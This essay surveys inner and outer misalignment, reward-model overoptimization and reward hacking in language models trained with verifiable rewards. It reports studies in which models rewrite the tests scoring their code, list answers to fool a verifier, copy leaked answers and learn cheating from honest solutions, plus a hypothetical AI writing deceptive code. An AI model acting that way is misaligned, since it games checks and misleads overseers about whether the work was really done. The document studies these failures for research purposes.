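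The problem also arises with real systems. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it would still explain the best ways to rob a grocery store. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to the paper by Shah and colleagues, the people who graded its training answers had instructions to put helpfulness first. InstructGPT's developers guessed that some graders would have given the robbery advice a high score and others a low one. The failure is goal misgeneralization if the graders would have preferred a polite refusal, and specification gaming if they would not.

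Shah agreed with a reader of the quiz who had a more basic objection to classifying failures by hypothetical rewards. Even if we know what reward a system would have received in a situation that never came up, that reward had no effect on the trained system.

A small change to CoinRun shows the force of this objection. Suppose its reward program had an extra line that gave 10 points for reaching the end wall whenever the coin was somewhere else. In training the coin was always at the end, so this line would never have run, and training would have produced the same agent. Yet the agent's failure on the new levels would count as outer instead of inner. This is a good reason to limit the score question to situations that occurred in training.

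### What counts as good feedback?

Another way to sort failures is to ask whether any of the training feedback was bad. If so, the failure is outer. If all of it was good and the system still behaves badly in new situations, the failure is inner. This test doesn't require imagining rewards on the farm, and its two categories match the two answers to the repair question.

But the classification still depends on what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both versions of the story describe inner failures, because the programmers approved only useful code. If good feedback must also take account of the AI's reasons for an output, the longer version describes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded code that the AI wrote to deceive them. The short version is then ambiguous, because it doesn't give the AI's reasons.

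The reasons behind a good output can affect what a model learns, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found in an experiment with three steps:

1. Have a language model solve programming problems under instructions that encourage it to cheat on the tests.
2. Remove every solution that cheats.
3. Train a model on the remaining solutions, leaving out the instructions that encouraged cheating.

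After this training, GPT-4o cheated more often than before, although the training data contained only honest solutions. The effect can occur even when the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training, though still more than it did after standard training.

The honest solutions came with the model's written reasoning. The researchers reported that half of the 146 training examples mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Turner concluded that training had reinforced this way of thinking along with the honest code. Readers suggested repeating the experiment without the written reasoning, which would test that explanation more directly.

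If good feedback concerns only outputs, this failure fits neither category well, because the feedback was good and the failure did not depend on a new kind of problem. If good feedback also concerns reasons, the failure is outer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) raises a similar issue with science questions. It conjectures that rewarding correct final answers encourages models to guess and check, since an answer found by searching earns the same reward as one the model derived.

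### Which cause mattered most?

Sometimes the feedback is slightly wrong and the system also generalizes badly. For such mixed cases, Ngo suggests asking whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases mainly caused the misbehaviour. One could estimate how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent it. If correcting a few training examples would be enough, the failure is clearly outer. If a strong inductive bias makes the misbehaviour hard to prevent by changing rewards, the failure is inner.

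This test depends only on the rewards the system received and on how it generalized from them. But rewards and generalization both contribute to everything a system does, and Ngo calls the classification rough. Shah adds that a failure often has no single root cause.

Suppose a network learns an unwanted rule if wrong labels and inductive bias together give that rule an advantage of more than 3 points. If each contributes 2 points, removing either would prevent the failure. If each contributes 4 points, removing only one would not. In both cases, there is no reason to call one the main cause.

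The classification can also change as training methods improve. Developers usually reward a system for what it does, but researchers have proposed rewarding a network partly for its internal activity. If that works, a failure that once looked inner could be reclassified as outer, because the training failed to penalise the right activity. Ngo considers this an advantage because it turns an obscure problem into one that developers can see how to fix. He puts reward tampering in a third category because neither inner nor outer seems right.

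### When the data belong to the specification

John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, had argued for moving much of what people call inner misalignment to the other side. The argument has three premises:

1. Outer alignment requires that every policy with the best possible score in training also behaves well in use.
2. Training was fully successful, so the learned policy has the best possible score.
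3. The learned policy behaves badly in use.

Outer alignment therefore failed. To avoid this conclusion while keeping the definition in premise 1, one has to reject premise 2 and blame the optimizer for missing a better policy.

By this argument, CoinRun is an outer failure if running to the right earned the most reward possible in training. The longer pull-request story is also an outer failure if no honest policy could have scored higher than the deceptive one. The only remaining inner failures are those in which an optimizer inside the trained system exploits a weakness in the training algorithm.

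Wentworth illustrates the division with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success. Birth control pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so wanting them did no harm there. He therefore calls birth control an outer failure, caused by the difference between that environment and the modern one. Masturbation was already possible in the ancestral environment and presumably wasted some effort, so he calls it an inner failure, which a perfect optimizer would have removed.

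The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is mainly about premise 1, which treats the training data as part of the specification. The argument for this premise is the same as for the pneumonia network, whose developers chose its X-rays as well as its scoring rule.

Pan and colleagues also count a reward as misspecified when it covers too little, such as a traffic reward that measures speed only near a junction. In that case, the traffic beyond the junction was present during training, but the reward didn't measure it. CoinRun's reward, by contrast, left out nothing that mattered in training, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

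In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Ngo objected that the definition makes nearly every failure in use an outer one, because developers can't make training identical to the real world or simulate every danger in advance. Even if a dangerous situation appeared in training, one could say it should have appeared more often. Ngo preferred to call bad behaviour outer only if the training reward function, or a natural generalization of it, would have rewarded that behaviour highly. However, it is unclear what the natural generalization would be on the farm.

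Wentworth replied that training doesn't have to match the real world exactly, provided the system is robust to the changes that matter. He accepted that one could separate this robustness from outer alignment. He later added to the post that the disagreement came largely from definitions, since the others were calling generalization errors "inner" whether or not the system contained an optimizer. He thought this was a reasonable way to divide the problems but found the names misleading.

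### Would unlimited data help?

Evan Hubinger, whose definition Wentworth had used, rejected this interpretation of it. His test assumes perfect training and unlimited data. A footnote in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* explains that the model must do as well as possible on all the data it ever encounters, including after training. CoinRun's reward passes, because a model that did as well as possible on every level it encountered would go for the coin wherever it was. Hubinger also classes deception as an inner failure, because a deceptive model must eventually misbehave on some input.

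Wentworth answered that unlimited data does not determine how often each situation appears, and gave medical scans as an example. A scan may not contain enough information to show whether a patient has cancer, so with unlimited data the same image would appear with both labels. Suppose 60% of patients with a particular image have cancer in the training data, but only 30% do where doctors later use the system. The more accurate answer is "cancer" in training and "no cancer" later, and more scans from the original source would not change this. The pneumonia network faced a similar problem when pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.

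Hubinger's definition also requires a reward for every situation the system will meet. The discussion of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* acknowledges that a reward may not be well defined over the whole world, in which case outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept". The pull-request AI is such a case, unless someone decides what reward a merge on the farm gets.

The table applies these tests to three cases. The CoinRun entry is based on the assumption that heading for the end of the level is a bad reason for reaching the coin.

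| Test | Boat race | CoinRun | Longer pull-request story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing objectives | Outer | Inner | Depends on the blueprint |
| Feedback, judged by outputs | Outer | Inner | Inner |
| Feedback, judged by outputs and reasons | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Wentworth's definition | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Hubinger's definition | Outer | Inner | Inner |

Every test gives the same answer for the boat race, but CoinRun counts as an inner failure only if the specification excludes both the training data and the agent's reasons.

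### Turner's case against the division

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) criticises the division as a plan for building safe AI. Under that plan, developers first find an objective that captures what people want, then get the AI to pursue exactly that objective. Turner thinks both steps are unnecessary and may be harder than the original problem.

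An AI that cares about getting high scores from a grader has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. If people want such an AI to make diamonds, for example, the grader must never overrate a plan that produces none, even when the AI is much smarter than its designers. Turner would rather train an AI to care about diamonds than about how a grader rates its plans.

Turner compares the training objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. On this view, developers should ask what each reward will reinforce in the system, and a reward that doesn't describe what they want isn't necessarily a mistake.

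Humans are Turner's main evidence that good values can develop without the two-step plan. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends is not trying to maximize the brain's reward signals. Turner counts this as only about one bit of evidence against the outer-inner division, enough to double the odds against it. Hubinger has also acknowledged that his terms rest on the mistaken assumption that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and have the model optimize it.

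The chisel comparison fits the robot arm that learned to stack bricks with the help of rewards for grasping and lifting them. But the boat also got rewards for intermediate steps, as points for hitting targets, and it learned from them to circle. Developers who accept Turner's view therefore still need to know whether unwanted behaviour earns more reward in training than the behaviour they want.

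### Do the wider definitions predict anything?

Wentworth's definition widens "specification" to include the training data, so it covers the star-and-moon network, the CoinRun agent and the boat. Geirhos and colleagues widen "shortcut" to include exploits of a reward, which unites shortcut learning with reward hacking. Many failures fit either of these broad terms. For example, IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that exploit hidden correlations in a training environment even though the reward is correct. One could call these failures shortcuts or blame them on the specification.

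According to a comment in *steve2152's shortform*, people commonly call behaviour "specification gaming" when it scores well on an evaluation, even if that evaluation played no part in training. When the term is used this way, we can't tell from the name why the system learned the behaviour.

Wentworth's argument predicts that if the unwanted policy already gets the best possible score, a better optimizer or more data in the same proportions won't rule it out. This should hold for the boat, the CoinRun agent and any network whose best training score depends on recognising the hospital. But the argument can't predict whether the CoinRun agent will go for the coin or the wall, because both policies get the best possible score. It also gives developers no basis for choosing between changing the reward and changing the levels, because both are part of the specification.

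The single-cause view predicts that a network will learn the easier of two tied rules, but it fits the merging cars poorly. The score question is more informative than either wide definition because it separates CoinRun, where new levels broke a tie, from the boat race, where new levels should not stop the boat from circling on the original course.

The repair question is less reliable. Some repairs change neither the feedback nor the tasks, so a successful repair doesn't always reveal the cause of a failure. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that generates a language model's answers using prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model as though the prompts had allowed it. The method reduced several kinds of gaming, including writing code to pass incorrect tests, although the faulty training signals stayed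 the same.

Shah concluded that researchers should stop trying to sort every failure into outer or inner. He considered CoastRunners a clear case of specification gaming and CoinRun a clear case of goal misgeneralization, but thought many other situations would not fit neatly into either category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still presents goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as two ways misalignment can arise. This is compatible with Shah's view as long as nobody assumes that every failure arises in only one of these ways.

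Shah found the distinction more useful for planning. Developers would decide what good feedback means, build a process that provides it, then look for new situations in which the AI would behave badly. If they decide that good feedback must not reward useful code written to deceive people, the process has to include checking the AI's reasoning for deception, which researchers have traditionally assigned to inner alignment.

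## Reward models: when a predictor's shortcut becomes an agent's exploit

Reinforcement learning may take thousands of hours of experience, so people can't judge everything an agent does in training. Developers can instead collect some human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer. They then train a second model, using the reward model's predictions as the reward. The reward model can learn a shortcut, as an image classifier can, and the second model can exploit its reward, as the boat did, so both failures can occur in one system.

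### From comparisons to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach works with deep neural networks. People watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour.

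For a language model, the procedure usually has four steps:

1. Have the model write two answers to the same prompt.
2. Ask a person which answer is better.
3. Repeat this for thousands of pairs, and train a reward model to give each answer a number that helps predict the choices.
4. Train the language model on further prompts, using that number as its reward.

Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards for two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

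exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, as with Elo ratings in chess. Answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. With a two-point lead, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if they chose the other.

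Developers then train the language model, which is now the policy, to maximise

average reward − λ × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the initial model's, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers and may misjudge very different ones.

### Where the two failures enter

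Suppose a good answer is one with many relevant facts, and every answer in the training data uses 20 words per fact. The quality rule gives one point per fact, and the length rule gives one point per 20 words. The numbers are invented.

| Training answer | Facts | Words | Quality rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, preferred | 3 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Pair 1, rejected | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
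| Pair 2, preferred | 4 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Pair 2, rejected | 2 | 40 | 2 | 2 |

Both rules give the preferred answer a two-point lead in each pair, so they have the same loss. The people chose correctly, but their choices are equally consistent with preferring better answers and preferring longer ones. This is underdetermined generalization, and a reward model may learn the length rule because length is easier to detect.

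Now the policy tries out answers to a new question, and the reward model scores them by length.

| New answer | Facts | Words | Quality rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 4 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Padded | 4 | 200 | 4 | 10 |
| Rambling | 2 | 300 | 2 | 15 |

The rambling answer earns the most reward, although any reader could see that it is the worst of the three. The policy is therefore trained on a misspecified objective. The answer to the score question differs between the two stages of training, because the rules tied when the reward model was learning, but the unwanted behaviour outscored the intended one when the policy was learning.

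How a repair works also depends on the model. If developers added comparisons in which the shorter answer is better, they would widen the range of training situations for the reward model but change the feedback for the policy.

### How much of the reward was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect with a 7-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards. The study used three sets of comparisons: human-judged answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and automatically generated dialogues (RLCD). Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

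| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which people or upvotes favoured the longer answer, or the data marked it as better | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after policy training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

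To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The figure for Stack may be higher partly because its answers were already close to a length limit before training.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Policies trained this way beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, while policies trained with the reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may have favoured long answers. But choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, so the judges' choices did not depend on length alone.

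In these data, always choosing the longer answer was less accurate than following the reward model, so length can have been only one of the cues the model used. When Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until neither longer nor shorter answers had an advantage, the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. This suggests that length had helped it predict the labels, although it also had fewer examples to learn from.

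Another repair suggests that much of the reliance on length was unnecessary. The researchers added training pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. They also found that the reward models were unsure about most training pairs, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A small number of easy examples may therefore have had a large influence, as the least-effort account of shortcuts predicts.

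Results for the final policies were mixed. On Stack, balancing the comparisons by length produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the balanced reward model still favoured longer answers, and its policy's answers won only 44% of the time. Changes to policy training, such as a higher KL penalty, often shortened answers, but the answers were still longer than the starting model's.

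### When more optimization makes answers worse

A flawed reward model can still be useful if developers stop optimizing against it early enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines when to stop. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Every label was correct by construction because the gold model's score counted as true quality.

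The researchers optimized against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. As optimization increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of KL, these formulas fit the results well:

- Best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

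Here α describes the initial benefit and β describes how quickly it wears off. The table uses the best-of-*n* formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,400, because selecting from the larger set mostly finds answers that the reward model overrates.

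Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the shortfall. Random error in the reward model makes true quality rise more slowly than the model's scores, but under simple assumptions about the noise it can't make true quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. Their example is a reward model trained only on data in which longer answers are better, which then favours length even where length no longer helps. That fits the definition of a shortcut, although the smallest reward models may also have lacked the capacity to imitate the gold model.

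Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger policy did not make it worse, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL. This differs from the motorway experiment, where only the larger networks found the exploit, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to study the effect of more data. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

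√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL that the developers allow. More comparisons therefore make it safe to optimize further, but the benefit grows slowly. When data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain means quadrupling log *M*, which would take someone from 100 comparisons to 100 million. Still, more correct feedback does help here, unlike in the boat race.

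### The hand in front of the ball

Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the video game Pong using only comparisons between clips of play from the start of training. The labels were correct because they came from the game's real score, but the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips did not give the reward model enough information about later play. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented the problem.

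The other failure, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, the hand moved between the camera and the ball, which fooled the people judging the clips into seeing a successful grasp. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior, and more comparisons from the same camera would have confirmed the mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges see depth.

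Krakovna and colleagues classify both faulty human feedback and poor generalization by a reward model as sources of specification gaming. This makes sense from the agent's side, because the agent receives a bad reward either way. But the Pong reward model generalized badly from correct labels, while the labels for the robot hand were themselves wrong. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction and note that their experiments cover only errors by the reward model, because their labels could not be wrong.

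### Repairs that treat the problem as shortcut learning

Several recent methods are designed to stop reward models from learning shortcuts without changing the original human choices. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) starts with a list of suspect features. Simple rules measure an answer's length and word variety, and a language model rates qualities such as flattery. Training then penalises the reward model when its scores correlate with these features.

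Their reward model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better answer, compared with 83.6% for a model of the same size with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Deciding which features belong on the list is difficult, though. Those that Ye and colleagues measured include helpfulness, which many developers would consider part of the goal.

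A list can also miss features that nobody expects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal that favoured words for mythical creatures. The signal was used to train a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

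*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, from January 2026, proposes a method that needs no list. It divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. In one test, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When they then added the phrase to test answers at random, a standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than that of one trained on clean data. With the new method, the gap was 1.7 points.

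The reason the method works is less clear. If length helps predict people's choices, the second predictor could use it, so training should push length out of the part that is meant to hold irrelevant features. The direction of a shortcut also depends on the data, as the standard reward model gave higher scores to shorter answers on mathematical problems.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the influence of training pairs that seem to teach a shortcut. Their program rewrites the preferred answer to remove surface features such as formatting, while trying to keep its content. If the answer's lead over the rejected one changes a lot, the pair gets less weight. When there is one rewrite and the preferred answer stays ahead, the weight is

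max(0.1, 1 − change in lead).

If the lead falls from 2.0 to 1.7, the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If it falls to 0.8, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model stopped being systematically misled but was still no better than chance. Calculating the weights once, before training, made the results worse because the model had not yet developed the shortcuts the weights were meant to detect.

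Liu and colleagues tested only reward models, not policies trained with them, and good results for one do not guarantee good results for the other. In the January 2026 experiments, a rival method called InfoRM chose the better answer to unfamiliar maths problems 82.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the standard reward model. Yet a policy trained with InfoRM solved only 49.9% of such problems, while one trained with the standard reward model solved 83.1%, up from 80.0% before training. The same paper treats goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning as other names for reward hacking, but these results are a reason to measure the predictor's errors and the policy's exploits separately.

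### The policy as an attacker

Accuracy tests can miss such weaknesses because they don't search for answers that a reward model overrates. Policy training does, because it searches for answers that a fixed reward model will score highly, much as an attacker making adversarial examples searches for a picture that a fixed classifier will misjudge.

The two problems also have a similar defence. Adversarial training adds altered pictures with correct labels to the training data. Similarly, developers can ask people to compare the policy's latest answers, then update the reward model with their judgements. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* such rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the gold score, if α and β stayed the same and the distances in each round added up. Wang and colleagues report later research in which repeated rounds slowed overoptimization, but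 with diminishing benefits.

The comparison has limits:

- An attacker makes changes too small to alter the correct label. A policy can change its answers completely, and people can easily see that an answer has become three times as long.
- An attacker is looking for mistakes, whereas policy training also rewards real improvements. That is why the gold score rises at first.
- The standard attack follows the classifier's gradient. Best-of-*n* sampling only chooses among answers that the policy would have written anyway.
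- An attacker deliberately deceives the classifier. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model in this way and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones. They used models from the GPT-3 series, so the warning matters more now.

### One learner or two

Gao and colleagues call overoptimization a special case of specification gaming, while Ye and colleagues call reward hacking a manifestation of shortcut learning. Both descriptions are understandable in the length example, where the reward model's shortcut causes the policy's exploit. But the shortcut and the exploit can still be different failures, because each can happen without the other. A reward model that overrates long answers is a poor predictor even if nobody trains a policy with it. And when Singhal and colleagues wrote a formula that rewarded length, they got similar policies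 without any model having learned a shortcut.

The case for a single failure is stronger from the developers' perspective. They put in comparisons of answers and get out a language model. The comparisons fit both a preference for better answers and a preference for longer ones, and the finished model writes longer answers. On this view, the reward model is just a part of one learner that generalized wrongly.

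Direct alignment algorithms support this view. They train the policy on the comparisons themselves, so there is no separate reward model for it to exploit, yet quality shows the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues also fit its results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

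Wang and colleagues go further and describe wordiness, flattery, made-up reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit one gap between the true objective and its proxy. But that gap can have two sources. If *u* is an answer's true value, *h* is the value people assign to it and *r* is the reward model's score on the same scale, then

*u* − *r* = (*u* − *h*) + (*h* − *r*).

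The robot hand exploited the difference between *u* and *h*, because people misjudged what they saw. In the Pong example the labels were correct, so the error was in the difference between *h* and *r*. More comparisons of the same kind can reduce only the difference between *h* and *r*.

Length bias can come from both the human judgements and the reward model. Wang and colleagues note that people may prefer a long answer because it looks thorough, even when a short one would be better. A reward model that learns this preference has predicted its judges correctly, so its developers need better judgements as well as a better reward model.

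## Language models that satisfy the checker instead of the task

On some tasks, developers can check answers automatically instead of using a reward model. A program called a verifier compares a mathematical answer with a known solution, or runs a model's code against a set of tests, and training rewards whatever passes. Developers widely use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer. A verifier does not reward answers for being long or flattering, but it checks only what its programmers specified.

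### A rule about trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle described some trains and their cars and labelled each train eastbound or westbound. The model had to write a short logical rule that explained the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on). A verifier that only checks whether every train gets the right direction will accept the list.

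The researchers caught these answers by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other properties the same. They then reran the verifier on the model's original answer, using the new names, and counted the answer as a shortcut if it had passed before and now failed.

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Trains with a red car go east | passes | passes |
| Train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west | passes | fails |

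The puzzles came in twenty levels of difficulty. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. About three-quarters of these shortcuts came from one small model, GPT-5 nano, but GPT-5 mini's were also concentrated in the harder levels. GPT-5 mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

More reasoning also helped GPT-5 mini find real rules. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it solved 8% at low effort and 44% at high effort. More reasoning also led it to answer more of the unsolved puzzles in that quarter with a list, from none at low effort to about 9% at medium effort and about 42% at high effort.

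Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with verifiable rewards behave this way, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models that definitely had this training produced no shortcuts either. Olmo 3.1, a later version with more of the same training, produced 13 shortcuts.

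Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train puzzles, changing only the verifier. One copy was rewarded for answers that passed under the original names, and the other for answers that passed under new names. The researchers also recorded the score that each of the first copy's answers would have received under new names. The first copy's two scores rose together for about 250 steps and then separated. By step 500, they differed by about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. For the copy rewarded under new names, the gap stayed near zero.

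Changing the feedback therefore prevented the failure while the puzzles stayed the same. The method of detection, however, came from research on shortcuts, which usually exposes them by testing a learner on changed data. The method worked here because a list depends on the trains' names, much as the star-and-moon network depended on position. Such tests can evidently detect specification gaming too, so a model's failure on one does not show that the training objective was sound.

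### When honest answers stop paying

On puzzles that a model could solve, a list earned the same reward as a correct rule. Anyone reading the answers during training could have seen that a list was not a rule, so this was not underdetermined generalization. On harder puzzles, a list usually earned more, because it still passed while the model's honest attempts at a rule mostly failed and earned nothing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* makes a similar point about science questions, where guessing and checking always does better than giving up.

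Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested whether a shortage of honest reward drives models to cheat. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them alter the tests that scored their code, though nothing in the prompt suggested doing so. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their code failed the new tests too. They then went back to solving problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any code would pass. The same three stages appeared in all five runs of each model.

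The researchers then varied how much reward the models could get from honest work. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating. Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner.

This only partly fits the idea that networks take the easiest route. The models could rewrite the tests from the start, but they stopped doing so while it earned little reward. They resumed once they had a way of rewriting the tests that earned more reward than doing the task as intended.

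### What the verdicts leave out

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that developers can't detect such cheating in training from the verifier's verdicts alone. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The average reward is the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted. The numbers below are invented.

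| Stage of training | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Late | 35% | 30% | 35% | 0.65 |

Reward has gone up and the model has become worse at the task. But the prompts, answers and verdicts would have been the same if every accepted answer had been correct, so no monitor that relies only on this record can tell the two cases apart. Because the record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong, no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers.

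More verdicts from the same verifier don't help, just as more laps of the same course would not have taught the boat to race. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers to check whether they are correct. In their experiments, a correction based on audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, even though it covered only some of the responses.

The proof applies to monitors that have no information about the task except what the verifier reports. A person who reads "train 0 goes east" knows it isn't a general rule, and the renaming test builds that knowledge into a program. Developers who understand the task can therefore do better than the proof's worst case, but that understanding has to come from outside the training record.

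### A sound check and a leaked answer

A model can also earn undeserved reward from a verifier that makes no mistakes. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems that included the answer, which looked like an identification number. The verifier accepted only right answers, but the model could get them by copying the number instead of solving the problem.

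To find out when the model was copying, the researchers replaced the number with a wrong one. If the model's answer changed from right to wrong, they counted the original answer as reward hacking. Reading the model's reasoning was less reliable because it often looked like a plausible solution. In a similar experiment with programming problems, a second language model that judged the written reasoning achieved an F1 score of only about 10%. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 100%.) The researchers' own method, which is based on how training on each piece of reasoning would change the model's weights, scored about 80%.

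Although the researchers call this reward hacking, it is more like the pneumonia network than the train puzzles. The verifier marked every answer correctly, but an irrelevant part of the input predicted which answers it would accept. When the model could not solve a problem, copying the leaked numbers scored higher than working honestly, just as recognising the hospital helped the pneumonia network when the lungs alone were not enough. Removing the leaked numbers would fix the training data without changing the verifier.

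The paper lists three sources of reward hacking: faulty verifiers, leaked answers and small sets of possible answers. Multiple-choice questions are an example of the third, since a model can reason badly and still choose the right answer by luck. Developers who find that a model fails on changed data still have to work out which source is responsible, because a better verifier will not fix a question that contains its own answer.

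### Cheating learned from honest solutions

In all these experiments, cheating earned reward during training. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) shows that rewarding cheating isn't always necessary, because its model cheated more after training only on honest solutions.

Each programming problem in the study came with several tests, one of which expected a wrong result. A correct program would fail that test, so the only way to pass them all was to write a special case for it. When told to pass the tests even if that required a special case, GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time. To find honest solutions, the researchers sampled ten answers per problem and checked the results by hand. The manual check caught two or three cases of cheating that their automatic judge had missed.

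They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions in two ways:

- With the prompt that encouraged cheating left in place, the model cheated less than before.
- With that prompt removed, it cheated more.
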